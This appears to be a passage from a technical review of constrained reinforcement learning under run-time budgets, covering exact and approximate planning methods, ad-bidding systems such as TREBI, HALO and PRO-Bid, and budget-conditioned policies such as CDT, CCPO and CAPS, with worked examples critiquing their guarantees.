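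McMahan and Zhu fix the budget in advance, but their method adapts easily to budgets set at run time. The budget affects future decisions only through the amount remaining, $b - \bar{c}$. If an engineer computes the table of values for every remaining budget from 0 to 100, it contains the best policy for every starting budget in that range, and a new user's budget determines where in the table to start. Learned methods that track the remaining budget, such as the ship-navigation system discussed later, lack this guarantee.

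*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability (2024)* also adds the total cost so far to the state, for planning problems with a chance of failure.

### When the exact method is practical

The running time grows in proportion to the number of different totals that can occur. In Safety Gym, each step costs 0 or 1 and the usual budget is 25, so there are only 26 safe totals. If Safety Gym had a manageable number of states, tracking cost would multiply it by at most 26. (Its robots actually have continuous positions and speeds, so the exact method does not apply directly, but one extra input to a neural network is cheap.)

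At the other extreme, suppose the costs double at each step, as in 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every combination of actions then gives a different total, so 30 steps produce more than a billion. McMahan and Zhu show that the precision of the costs largely determines which case applies. If each cost takes $k$ bits to write down, there are at most $H \times 2^{k+1}$ totals for a single budget. They note that real computers use fixed precision, which technically makes every real problem tractable, but that the method can still be too computationally demanding. With 32-bit costs, the limit is more than eight billion totals per step of the episode.

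The guarantee also depends on knowing every cost that an action can produce. Suppose an action nearly always costs 1 but costs 50 once in 100,000 attempts. If the cost of 50 never appears in the training data, the method will allow the action when 20 units of budget remain. McMahan and Zhu leave open how to learn a safe policy without exceeding the budget during learning.

### Allowing a small overspend

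When there are too many totals to track, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of $\ell = \epsilon/H$, where $\epsilon$ is the overspend that the user will tolerate and $H$ is the number of steps. Rounding removes less than $\ell$ from each step's cost, so the true total exceeds the recorded one by at most $\epsilon$. With 20 steps, a budget of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, $\ell$ is 0.005, and the algorithm needs to track only 2,001 totals.

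Rounding down slightly understates the costs, so the policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that keeps strictly to the budget. The method is fast as long as no single cost is far larger than the budget. This condition is easy to meet when costs can't be negative, because the policy could never take a step that cost more than the whole budget.

A user who can't accept any overspend can run the same algorithm with a budget of $b - \epsilon$. The true total then stays within $b$, but the algorithm guarantees only the best reward achievable with the smaller budget. With the two jobs above, even a tolerance of 0.01 halves the guaranteed reward.

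In experiments, the loss was usually much smaller. McMahan and Zhu generated random knapsack problems, with costs and rewards between 0 and 1, and ran both versions on them. The version that may overspend earns at least the best possible reward and the strict version earns at most that, so if their rewards are close, both are near the best. With up to 50 steps and a tolerance of 10% of the budget, the rewards were close even in the worst of ten trials.

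In the speed tests, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the rounded method handled 100 steps in two seconds. But the budgets were 15 and 100, and no step could add more than 1 to the total, so no policy could have exceeded them. The tests measure how the running time grows with the number of totals, but not how well the method chooses when the budget is tight.

### Later work: exact budgets and mixed constraints

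For a single budget, a later method by McMahan (2024) avoids the choice between a strict budget and a good reward by rounding rewards instead of costs. For each reward target, it finds a policy that reaches roughly that target at the lowest worst-case cost, then picks the policy for the highest target whose cost fits the budget. That policy never exceeds the budget, and its reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best, provided that the rewards are not extremely large. With the two jobs and a budget of 10, a small enough $\epsilon$ guarantees that the policy does both.

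This method also suits budgets set at run time, although McMahan does not present it that way. The algorithm uses the budget only at the end, when it picks a target, so a new starting budget requires only a lookup, not retraining. However, the method may be slow on long episodes. The bound on its running time grows with the seventh power of the episode length, so an episode twice as long could take 128 times as long to solve.

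The method does not extend to two budgets, where even finding a safe policy is hard. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) therefore allows a small overspend again, and handles any fixed number of constraints of different kinds. A lay summary of the paper describes a vehicle with an anytime limit on fuel, an average limit on carbon dioxide and a limit on the probability of excessive wear. Each extra constraint raises the exponent of the episode length in the running-time bound by six, so the exponent is thirteen with two constraints.

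Allowing a small overspend doesn't make every version of the problem easy. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes (2026)* studies limits on parts of a task and proves that finding a nearly optimal policy that applies the same rule at every step is NP-hard, even with some fixed amount of slack in both the reward and the constraints.

Some recent papers use "anytime" in another sense, for constraints that hold at every training iteration. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning (2025)*, the policy meets an expected-cost constraint at every iteration with a chosen level of confidence. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow (2025)* also uses the word this way. Such a guarantee is useful for a system that learns while deployed, but a limit on expected cost would still permit the policy that exceeds the budget by $M - 10$.

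### What the hardness results mean in practice

NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so typical ones may still be quick to solve. McMahan and Zhu say worst-case analysis may be too pessimistic here and suggest studying average cases or cases with slightly perturbed costs. A delivery robot's energy costs are unlikely to form the kind of number puzzle the proof relies on.

The results also don't justify falling back on average cost. With one budget, the hard part is finding the best policy, and most users would accept a safe policy that earns slightly less reward. Recording the accumulated cost is also easy, and Proposition 1 shows how much a policy can lose without it.

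For large systems, a bigger obstacle is that the proofs assume an exact solution or one with a controlled rounding error, and neural networks provide neither. McMahan compared three methods on knapsack problems: a textbook algorithm, his own rounding method and a version that used function approximation, the general technique behind neural-network policies. The textbook algorithm always stayed within the budget, and the rounding method almost always did. The function-approximation version was the fastest but exceeded the budget most, and he expects it to be the only practical choice for very large problems.

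## Ad bidding at Meituan: a new target from every advertiser

Lin and colleagues designed TREBI (Trajectory-based REal-time Budget Inference) for problems in which users set budgets after training, and tested it for ten days in live auctions on Meituan's advertising platform. McMahan and Zhu's exact method would be impractical there because it needs a list of every possible state, and each state includes details of the user, the advert and the advertiser's day so far. TREBI learns from recorded auctions instead. Lin and colleagues write that, in theory, it satisfies the constraint in every episode with probability one, but 14.69% of its episodes in the live test broke the constraint.

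### The bidding task

Each morning, an advertiser sets a target return on investment (ROI). ROI is the value of the sales that the adverts bring in, divided by what the advertiser pays for them, so a target of 3 means three yuan of sales for every yuan spent. The advertiser also sets a spending limit for the day and pays only when a bid wins. Each episode covers one day of bidding for one advertiser.

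The policy does not set prices directly. It picks a multiplier $k$ between 0.5 and 1.5, which goes into the formula

$$\text{bid} = k \cdot \frac{\text{pCTR} \cdot \text{pCVR} \cdot \text{pGMV}}{\text{target ROI}}.$$

The top line multiplies three predictions: the chance of a click, the chance that a click leads to a purchase, and the value of that purchase. With a 5% chance of a click, a 10% chance of a purchase and a purchase worth 120 yuan, showing the advert should bring in 0.60 yuan on average. If the target is 3 and $k = 1$, the bid is 0.20 yuan, which meets the target exactly if the predictions are right. A higher $k$ wins more slots but at a lower return.

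The reward is the advertiser's payment, so the policy is trained to spend as much of the advertiser's money as it can, while the ROI target protects the advertiser.

Each advertiser's target stays fixed for the whole day, so these real-time budgets never change during an episode.

### Turning a return target into a budget

A ratio such as ROI doesn't add up over steps, so it does not fit the standard model directly. Lin and colleagues get round this by dividing sales by the most the advertiser will pay, $P_{\max}$, instead of by what it actually pays. With $\text{gmv}_t$ for the sales from step $t$, the requirement becomes

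$$\frac{\sum_t \text{gmv}_t}{P_{\max}} > \text{ROI} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_t (-\text{gmv}_t) < -\text{ROI} \cdot P_{\max}.$$

The cost of each step is the negative of its sales, and the budget is $-\text{ROI} \cdot P_{\max}$. For an advertiser with an ROI target of 3 and a limit of 1,000 yuan, the budget is −3,000. A sale of 200 yuan moves the remaining budget to −2,800, so the remaining budget is the negative of the sales still to be made.

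This version is stricter than the target the advertiser set. Suppose the policy spends only 500 yuan and brings in 2,000 yuan of sales. The actual return is 4, above the target, but sales fall short of 3,000, so the constraint is violated. Summing $\text{ROI} \times \text{payment} - \text{sales}$ over winning bids, with a safety budget of zero, would match the advertiser's target exactly. Lin and colleagues do not specify which version their violation rate uses, so it may include some days on which advertisers got the return they asked for.

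Negative costs also change what a cautious policy looks like. Bidding software can always respect a spending limit by declining to bid, but a policy that never bids makes no sales and always misses this target. Even perfect bidding can't make customers buy, so no algorithm could meet the target with probability one. TREBI's theory assumes costs of zero or more, so it doesn't strictly cover the task. *Generative Large-Scale Pre-trained Models for Automated Ad Bidding Optimization* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Meituan system that enforces the spending budget as a hard constraint but treats performance targets as soft ones, because they depend on what users do after the auction.

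### Planning with a diffusion model

TREBI trains a diffusion model on recorded episodes. Training adds random noise to a recorded sequence of states and actions, a little at a time, until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. The network can then turn fresh noise into new sequences that resemble the recorded ones. Two other networks learn to estimate a sequence's total reward and total cost.

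The budget comes in only when the system is running:

1. Set the remaining budget $z$ to the user's budget $b$.
2. Observe the current state and fill a plan with random noise.
3. Remove the noise step by step, each time nudging the plan in a direction $g$ and resetting its first state to the observed one.
4. Produce several plans this way, choose the one with the highest estimated reward among those within $z$, and carry out its first action only.
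5. Observe the cost $c$, update $z$ to $(z - c)/\gamma$, and plan again.

The direction of the nudge depends on whether the plan's estimated cost $C$ is within the remaining budget:

$$g = \begin{cases} \alpha \nabla R & \text{if } C \le z, \\ \alpha(\nabla R - n \nabla C) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first case pushes the plan towards higher estimated reward. The second also pushes it towards lower cost, with a weight $n$ that Lin and colleagues set to 1,000 for the bidding task. The same $n$ works for every budget because the penalty applies only when a plan's cost exceeds the remaining budget, whereas the weight on cost in a Lagrangian method fits only the budget used in training.

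The working system departs from the theory in two ways. First, in the theory the chance of an over-budget plan falls to zero only as $n$ grows without limit, but raising $n$ to 10,000 on a simulated swinging pole lowered the reward and made violations worse, because very abrupt guidance disrupts the removal of noise. Second, the system plans only part of an episode, while the theory covers whole episodes. Plans were 32 steps long for the walking robots, whose episodes last 1,000 steps, and 128 steps long for bidding. The live test averaged about 1,600 bidding records per advertiser per day, if every advertiser was active throughout, so a plan probably covered a small part of the day. Longer plans gave higher reward and fewer violations on the swinging pole but take more computation.

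### What the recorded data must contain

Theorem 4.1 describes the ideal set of plans. Let $p$ be the distribution of recorded episodes and $q$ the distribution of plans. The aim is to choose the $q$ with the highest expected reward, subject to two conditions. Every plan must be within budget, and $q$ must stay close to the data:

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \le \epsilon.$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the plans near situations that the data cover, where the estimates are more reliable.

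The closest safe distribution to the data is the data themselves with the over-budget episodes removed. If a share $s$ of recorded episodes is within budget, the divergence of this distribution is $-\ln s$. A solution therefore exists only if $-\ln s \le \epsilon$, or equivalently

$$s \ge e^{-\epsilon}.$$

When this holds, the best $q$ drops the over-budget episodes and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by $e^{\alpha R}$, which favors episodes with higher reward. Here is an example with three kinds of recorded episode, a budget of 10 and $\epsilon = 0.28$, which gives $\alpha \approx 0.69$. Each extra unit of reward then doubles an episode's weight.

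| Cost | Reward | Share of data | Share of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 40% | 33% |
| 8 | 2 | 40% | 67% |
| 20 | 5 | 20% | 0% |

If a user sets a budget of 6, only the first kind of episode qualifies, and $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.92. With a budget of 4, no episode in the data qualifies, and no value of $\epsilon$ is large enough.

Lin and colleagues call the condition mild because recorded data usually come from several policies with a range of costs. Taken alone, the condition is mild, since only 5% of the recorded episodes need to be within budget when $\epsilon = 3$. But a large $\epsilon$ weakens the next part of the theory.

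### When the reward guarantee says nothing

A plan's reward may differ from what the policy earns when it acts. Lin and colleagues bound the difference by the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the data grow and one that comes from randomness in the environment. The second term is

$$\frac{2R_{\max}(1-\gamma^{L+1})}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\epsilon}{2}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or loss possible in one step and $L$ is the episode length. The fraction in front of the square root is the largest difference that could exist between any two total rewards, with one policy gaining $R_{\max}$ at every step and the other losing it. Once $L\epsilon/2$ reaches 1, the bound only repeats that the error can't exceed the largest possible error.

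To avoid this, $\epsilon$ must be below $2/L$, and Theorem 4.1 then requires more than $e^{-2/L}$ of the recorded episodes to be within budget. Proposition 4.3, which compares TREBI's ideal policy with other safe policies, doubles the error term, so it requires even safer data.

| Episode length | Safe data needed for the reward bound | Safe data needed for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
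| 100 | 98% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.95% |

These are demanding figures for a method whose stated advantages include learning from data that an unconstrained policy collected.

The term disappears in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, but auctions are not deterministic because rival bids and customers' purchases vary. The bidding data came from policies that already aimed at ROI targets. BCORLE(λ), an earlier method that takes the penalty weight on cost as an input, handled 60% of the advertisers. In the live test, it missed the target in 18.66% of episodes. If its miss rate was similar on the recorded days, about 81% of the data met the target, so $\epsilon$ would have to be at least 0.21 and the bound would be informative only for episodes of nine steps or fewer.

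Because the bound is uninformative, the evidence for TREBI's bidding performance comes from the live test, not the theory. Bounds of this kind allow for the worst case, so an uninformative one does not show that the algorithm works badly.

### Planned episodes and executed episodes

The safety guarantee is a separate result. For every episode $\tau$ drawn from the ideal distribution of plans, Proposition 4.3 states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

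$$C(\tau) - b \le K \sum_{t} \frac{\gamma^t}{\sqrt{N_t}}.$$

The sum allows for errors in the learned costs. $N_t$ counts how often the data contain the exact state and action at step $t$, and $K$ is a constant that depends on $\delta$. The allowance shrinks as the counts rise. But with continuous states, such as a robot's position, the same state and action almost never occur twice, so collecting more data would barely shrink it.

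A more serious limitation is that the bound covers planned episodes but not necessarily executed ones. In the appendix, Lin and colleagues assert that the policy also has zero probability of exceeding its estimated budget when it acts in the environment that the data describe. That follows only if the environment is deterministic, because otherwise the executed episode can differ from the plan.

A small example shows why. The budget is 10, and the policy chooses once between a cautious action and a gamble. The cautious action has a reward of 1 and no cost. The gamble has a reward of 10, but one time in ten it causes a breakdown with a cost of 50. The two actions appear equally often in the recorded episodes, so 95% of the episodes are within budget.

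The ideal distribution removes the 5% of episodes that ended in a breakdown. In the remaining episodes the gamble always succeeds, and its higher reward gives it extra weight. A policy that follows this distribution gambles in at least 47% of episodes. Every planned episode has zero cost, but at least 4.7% of the executed ones have a cost of 50, and that share approaches 10% as the policy favours the gamble more strongly.

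More data would not fix this, because the same selection would remove the breakdowns from a data set of any size. Replanning does not help either, because the policy incurs the whole cost before the next plan. It helps more when costs build up gradually and the policy can still adjust.

Something similar can happen in bidding. Some recorded days met their targets because the bids were good, and others because a customer happened to make a large purchase. A planner that favours days that met their targets will learn from both kinds, although it can reproduce only the bids.

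### Results in simulation

Lin and colleagues first tested TREBI on seven simulated tasks, including three with walking robots, at budgets from 20% to 100% of a maximum. They trained TREBI once for each data set but retrained two of the comparison methods for every budget. On the walking robots, they ran 60 test episodes per budget, and nearly all of TREBI's episodes stayed within budget when the budget was at least 60% of the maximum.

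The maximum budget was usually the average cost of an unconstrained policy, so the largest budgets were not very demanding. At the smallest budgets, TREBI did better with data from the whole course of a robot's training than with data from a more skilled robot. The skilled robots moved faster, and speed was the cost in these tasks, so their data contained fewer low-cost episodes. This agrees with Theorem 4.1's condition on the data. But the robots' physics is deterministic, so these tasks barely test the difference between planned and executed episodes.

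### Ten days of live auctions

For the live test, Lin and colleagues trained TREBI and four rivals on a month of bidding data, about 1.94 billion records from 42,376 advertisers. They then ran all five on the platform for ten days and evaluated them on 485,904,618 bidding records from 29,660 advertisers. Each advertiser switched between the five policies, so no method could benefit from having easier advertisers.

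| Method | Budgets used in training | Total payments, relative to BCQ-Lag | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREBI | None; applied when planning | +7.15% | 14.69% |
| BCORLE(λ) | Many | +1.55% | 18.66% |
| CPQ | Mean only | −0.76% | 20.75% |
| BCQ-Sauté | Many | −2.55% | 21.49% |
| BCQ-Lag | Mean only | 0 | 22.94% |

TREBI brought in the highest payments and violated the constraint least often. Improving on both is encouraging, because a method can often reduce violations just by giving up reward.

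The comparison behind the 7.15% figure favors TREBI, though, because Lin and colleagues trained BCQ-Lag and CPQ only at the mean budget, while budgets ranged from 20 to about 2,000. BCORLE(λ) can adapt to different budgets, so it is a fairer comparison. TREBI's payments were about 5.5% higher than BCORLE(λ)'s, and its violation rate was about a fifth lower.

Even though BCQ-Sauté receives the remaining budget as an input, it had lower payments than both methods trained at the mean budget and more violations than CPQ. One possible reason is that Sauté assumes positive costs, so Lin and colleagues had to adapt it by adding a large reward for reaching the sales target. The bidding formula may also have narrowed the differences between methods, because it divides by the target ROI, which lowers the bids of more demanding advertisers under every policy.

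Chance is unlikely to explain TREBI's lead over BCORLE(λ). If every advertiser was active every day and the five methods shared the days equally, each method had about 59,000 episodes. The standard error of TREBI's violation rate would then be about 0.15 percentage points, while its lead is almost 4 points. The true uncertainty is larger because advertisers on the same day face the same market, but it would have to be many times larger to explain the lead.

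A violation rate of 14.69% still means missing the target about one day in seven. If TREBI had bid for all 29,660 advertisers every day, about 4,360 would have missed their targets on an average day. The published results also leave out the size of the shortfalls. With a target of 3, a return of 2.95 and a return of 1 each count as one violation, though an advertiser may hardly notice the first.

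### Why so many days miss the target

Lin and colleagues attribute the violations to the platform's extremely large scale and widely varying budgets. The variation is a plausible cause because the data contain fewer examples of unusual targets. Scale is a less convincing explanation because adding more advertisers of the same kind raises the number of violations but not the proportion.

Luck probably matters too, especially for advertisers with few sales. Suppose an advertiser needs three sales a day to meet its target, and the policy's bids produce four a day on average. If sales arrive independently, the daily number follows a Poisson distribution, and the advertiser misses its target on 24% of days. Over a week with the same bidding, it needs 21 sales and expects 28, and it falls short in only about 7% of weeks.

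*Beyond Single-Episode Optimization* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem on AliExpress, Alibaba's international shopping site. Many advertisers there make so few sales that one day's return is statistically unreliable, and a misleading figure may lead them to cut or stop their spending. Platforms therefore judge returns over a sliding window, typically seven days, while the budget still applies to each day separately.

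A sliding window creates a new real-time budget every morning, even if the advertiser changes nothing. Suppose an advertiser with a target return of 3 has spent 6,000 yuan over the past six days and made 17,000 yuan of sales. If it spends another 1,000 yuan today, it needs 21,000 yuan of sales over the week, so today's adverts must bring in 4,000 yuan, a return of 4. Today's result also counts towards the next six windows. Wu and colleagues' system therefore forecasts the market for the coming days and scores each candidate plan against every window it affects.

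The market can change as well as the target, so $P$ can change along with $b$, as it does for a car in the rain. *TUGB* (2026), another paper on automated bidding, describes auctions and web traffic as changing too quickly for fixed parameter estimates to be feasible.

### Later bidding systems

Dong, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *HALO*, a study from the shopping platform Shopee, that about a third of campaigns change their budgets or ROI targets within a single auction day, which makes once-a-day changes look slow.

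HALO uses bidding runs that missed their budgets. A run that was supposed to spend 100 yuan but spent 150 is still a good example of how to spend 150. HALO relabels each run with the amount it actually spent, then fits a smooth curve that gives a bid multiplier for any remaining budget. A second curve predicts the sales the remaining money will bring in. If those sales would leave the return below target, the system plans to spend less.

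Dong and colleagues tested HALO on AuctionNet, a simulated auction benchmark based on real bidding data. HALO met the ROI target in 91.7% to 93.8% of test periods, at budgets from 50% to 150% of the standard one. An older method, USCB, met the target at least as often at every budget but won 20% to 30% fewer conversions (purchases or other actions that the advertiser wants). The budget changed between runs, so these tests do not directly measure how well HALO handles the mid-day changes that motivated it.

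HALO's rates look much better than TREBI's, but HALO was tested in a simulator and TREBI in live auctions. Even results on the same simulator can be hard to compare. The Decision Transformer, a standard model that predicts the next action from past events and a target reward, missed its target in 12.5% to 14.6% of periods in Dong and colleagues' tests. In *PRO-Bid* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which also used AuctionNet, it missed in 45.8% of episodes. The two groups used different training data and different forms of the constraint, and those choices evidently matter more than most of the differences between algorithms.

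*PRO-Bid* comes from Alibaba's international business. Its policy receives two running totals, the money left to spend and the sales still needed, whereas TREBI's constraint combines the target and the spending limit into one number. When the policy overspends, the money left falls faster than the sales still needed, and the policy bids more cautiously. Removing the total for money left raised the violation rate on AuctionNet from 23% to 29%.

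In a seven-day live test on 10% of an e-commerce platform's traffic, *PRO-Bid* increased the value of goods sold by 7.07% over the existing system and the rate of constraint compliance by 6.18%. Both figures are relative because the absolute ones are commercially confidential. A 6.18% relative improvement would raise compliance from 80% to about 85%, preventing about a quarter of violations, or from 90% to nearly 96%, preventing more than half.

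In other live tests, compliance rose less or the reported results were mainly about sales. *Generative Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Competitive Auctions via Diffusion Completer-Aligner* (2025) describes a week-long trial on the video platform Kuaishou, with about 14,700 campaigns a day. Conversions rose by 2.0%, and the proportion of cost-capped campaigns that met their limit rose by 1.85%. At Taobao, Alibaba's main Chinese marketplace, *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) reports a 3% rise in the value of goods sold, and 5% for a product that lets advertisers set a target return. Lei and colleagues report that Meituan's later system raised sales value by 2.18% and ROI by 10.68%. Large gains for a few advertisers could raise overall ROI, so it does not show how many advertisers met their own targets.

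The Kuaishou trial is also relevant to Lin and colleagues' worry that diffusion planning is slow. The new method, which also uses a diffusion model, added 6 milliseconds to each calculation, and the platform could have allowed up to 26. The system can easily tolerate this delay because it updates its bidding parameters only about every 20 seconds instead of planning again for each auction.

Systems that accept new budgets without retraining may still need retraining for other reasons. The *PRO-Bid* policy takes each advertiser's budget and target at run time, but its developers keep training it on the latest 14 days of auctions, about 300,000 episodes, to keep up with changes in the market.

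## Policies that take the budget as an input

TREBI handles a new budget by planning again at each step, which takes computation. A quicker approach is to train a policy that takes the budget as an extra input alongside the state:

$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, b).$$

A user can change the budget by entering a different number, without retraining anything, and each decision takes only a quick calculation. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a crop-spraying drone, where the reward is the area sprayed and the cost is battery power. They add that decision-makers could try several budgets and compare the results.

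The difficulty is that training covers only some budgets, and a user may ask for one that it didn't cover.

### Choosing the price after training

The strongest baseline against TREBI in the Meituan test was BCORLE(λ), which takes the penalty weight on cost, $\lambda$, as its extra input instead of the budget. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2021, *BCORLE(λ)*) designed it to hand out coupons on Taobao Deals, an Alibaba shopping app with over 10 million daily users. Users get a coupon worth 0.50 to 1.10 yuan when they first open the app each day. The cost is the coupon's value, and the reward is 0 if the user returns the next day and −1 otherwise.

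Earlier methods chose a value of $\lambda$, the weight on cost, then trained a policy, measured its cost and adjusted $\lambda$, often by bisection (repeatedly halving the range of possible values). They had to train again for each new value. BCORLE(λ) instead copies every recorded step once for each $\lambda$ on a preset list, replaces the reward with $r - \lambda c$, and trains one policy on all the copies. A second network estimates the policy's average cost at each $\lambda$. For a budget $b$, the system picks a $\lambda$ whose estimated cost lies between $b - \delta$ and $b$, where $\delta$ is a small margin. In a simulation with 21 values of $\lambda$, training took 0.44 hours, compared with 2.19 hours for the older approach.

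The cost estimates have to be accurate. In the live trial, the budget was 4.1 yuan per user per week and the margin $\delta$ was 0.1. Four standard estimators had errors of 0.15 to 0.28 yuan, larger than the margin, while Zhang and colleagues' estimator had an error of 0.02.

Over two weeks in March 2021, the policy spent an average of 4.07 yuan per user in the first week and 4.05 in the second, against a budget of 4.1. Users opened the app on an average of 5.83 and 5.99 days in those weeks, compared with 5.04 and 5.31 under one of the platform's existing systems. An average limit makes sense here because Alibaba pays for all the coupons, so a user who costs 7 yuan can be offset by others who cost 3.50. Because the budget was the same in both weeks, the trial did not test whether the policy could handle a change in budget.

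### Asking for a reward and a cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it from the Decision Transformer, which has only a target reward. (Some of them also built the DSRL benchmark.)

In training, CDT labels every step of a recorded episode with the reward and cost still to come. The network learns to predict the recorded action from these labels and the recent states and actions. At run time, the user might set targets of 80 for reward and 10 for cost. After each step, the system subtracts the reward and cost just received from these targets, so the cost target is the remaining budget.

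The reward and cost targets can conflict. If a user asks for more reward than any recorded episode earned at that cost, the network may go over budget to reach it. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add training examples with impossible requests. Suppose the best recorded episode with a cost of at most 30 earned a reward of 45 at a cost of 20. To create an example that requests a reward of 60 at a cost of 30, they copy this episode and add 15 to its reward labels and 10 to its cost labels. The network thus learns to respond to an impossible request by imitating the best safe behavior in the data.

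This relabelling roughly halved CDT's average normalised cost on five robot tasks with a budget of 10, from 1.54 without the added examples to 0.72 with them. A plain Decision Transformer with a cost target averaged 4.42.

The method assumes that a policy can repeat the best recorded episodes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in very random environments, some episodes combine high reward and low cost only because they began in a lucky position. They filter out unusual episodes and copy a sample of good ones instead of always copying the best. This reduces TREBI's problem with gambles that happened to succeed but can't remove it, because the filter misses lucky episodes that are common.

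### Learning from a few budgets

CCPO, introduced in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learns online. It has four steps:

1. Collect experience with policies that aim for a few budgets, such as 20, 40 and 60.
2. Learn to estimate future reward and cost for any budget in the target range.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the best action probabilities for many budgets, including ones that no policy has tried.
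4. Train one network to reproduce those probabilities from the state and the budget.

Step 2 separates each estimate into two parts:

$$Q(s, a \mid b) = \psi(s,a)^{\top} w(b).$$

Here $\psi$ is a vector of features of the state and action, and $w$ is a vector of weights that depends only on the budget, so only $w$ changes for a new budget. In step 3, CCPO solves a small optimisation problem for each budget to find the Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint.

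At run time, only the network from step 4 is needed. It receives the state and the budget for the whole episode, but not the cost so far. The policy therefore can't become more careful as it uses up its budget, unless the state reveals past costs.

*Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces CCAC, an offline method that gives the budget to both the actor, which is the policy, and the critics, the networks that estimate the policy's future reward and cost. A critic's estimates can be badly wrong for actions missing from the data, so CCAC models how the mix of states and actions depends on the budget and uses this model to regularise the training of the actor and critics. Once trained, the actor needs only the state and the budget to choose an action. Guo and colleagues report better results than existing methods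 on DSRL.

### Switching between a bold and a cautious policy

Chemingui and colleagues' method, CAPS, uses the budget only when it chooses an action. In its main version, it trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost. For each action, it also learns $Q^r$, an estimate of the future reward, and $Q^c$, an estimate of the future cost if the system takes that action and then follows the cost-minimising policy.

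At each step, each policy proposes an action. CAPS keeps the proposals that satisfy

$$\text{cost so far} + Q^c(s,a) \le b$$

and picks the one with the higher $Q^r$. If neither passes, it takes the action with the lower $Q^c$.

The two policies share most of one neural network but have separate final layers. Chemingui and colleagues also tried adding policies that balance reward and cost in different proportions. Four policies did somewhat better than two, but eight did little better than four.

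They also tried estimating the future cost of each policy separately, instead of assuming that the cautious policy would take over. Under these estimates, both proposals often exceeded the limit, so the system kept choosing the lower-cost action and earned little reward.

### Asking for 30, then for 5

Suppose an engineer trains a policy on budgets of 20, 40 and 80, and users then ask for 30 and for 5. As in the earlier example, suppose the best reward at a mean cost of $c$ is $10\sqrt{c}$, so the correct Lagrange multiplier for a budget $b$ is $5/\sqrt{b}$.

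With BCORLE(λ) and only the three values of λ that fit the training budgets, a user who asks for a budget of 30 gets the policy for 20. That policy is safe, but its reward is 44.7 when 54.8 was possible. A longer list of values would reduce the loss. If they were 0.05 apart, the system could choose 0.95, which gives a mean cost of 27.7. For a budget of 5, none of the three values works, since the lowest mean cost among their policies is 20. The system can detect this before it acts if its cost estimates are right.

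Other budget-conditioned policies interpolate between training budgets with a smooth function. As a simple model, suppose a policy has learned the correct penalty weight for budgets of 20, 40 and 80 and fits a quadratic through those three points.

| Budget requested | Price on the curve | Correct price | Resulting mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 2.24 | 11.8 |

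At a budget of 30, the curve is accurate enough to keep the policy within budget. At a budget of 5, it sets the penalty weight too low, and the policy incurs more than twice the cost the user allowed. CCPO smooths its value estimates instead of the penalty weight, but it has the same problem outside its training range. CCAC does too, because a model of the recorded actions can identify an unfamiliar action but can't determine its true cost.

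Suppose the recorded episodes used to train CDT have total costs of exactly 20, 40 or 80. If the requested budget is 30, the relabelled examples steer CDT towards the 20-cost episodes. If it is 5, training gives no clear indication of what CDT will do, because a remaining cost of 5 appears in the data only late in episodes, after most of the cost has been incurred. If CDT goes over budget, subtracting the incurred cost makes the target negative, which never happens in the training data because future costs can't be negative.

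CAPS does not train on particular budgets, but it could learn from the same recorded episodes. Suppose the cautious policy has an expected cost of 8 from the start and one bold action would add 1. With a budget of 30, the bold action passes the test at first. If the accumulated cost later reaches 22 and the cautious policy would still add 8, the bold action would bring the expected total to 31, so CAPS switches to the cautious action. With a budget of 5, neither action passes, so CAPS is cautious from the first step. Its expected cost of 8 is still over budget, but by less than that of the policy with the quadratic curve. An expected cost of 8 is possible even though every recorded episode had a cost of at least 20, because offline learning can combine low-cost steps from different episodes.

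### What the proofs cover

Zhang and colleagues prove that their pricing problem has a solution, but this does not guarantee that the learned policy stays within the budget. Liu and colleagues list the lack of a rigorous safety guarantee among CDT's limitations.

CCPO has a bound on average cost. With $N$ training budgets that divide a target interval evenly, the discounted expected cost exceeds any budget in the interval by at most

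$$\frac{G}{N^{\beta}},$$

at a chosen level of confidence. The constant $G$ grows with the size and number of the cost features and with the error in approximating $w(b)$ by a polynomial. The exponent $\beta$ grows with the degree of that polynomial. More training budgets therefore tighten the bound, but it applies only if the features really separate as described and the approximation errors follow a normal distribution. It doesn't cover a request for 5 if the target interval starts at 20. Even a request for 30 is not strictly covered in the example above, because 20, 40 and 80 are not evenly spaced.

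CAPS comes closest to a guarantee for individual episodes. Let $V_t$ be the lowest expected future cost at step $t$ and $z_t$ the remaining budget. If $Q^c$ is exactly right, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{future cost}] \le \max(V_t, z_t) + (H-t)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much chance can matter in a single step. To find it, take an action, compare the lowest expected future cost after its best and worst possible outcomes, and repeat for every action in every state. The largest difference is $\epsilon$.

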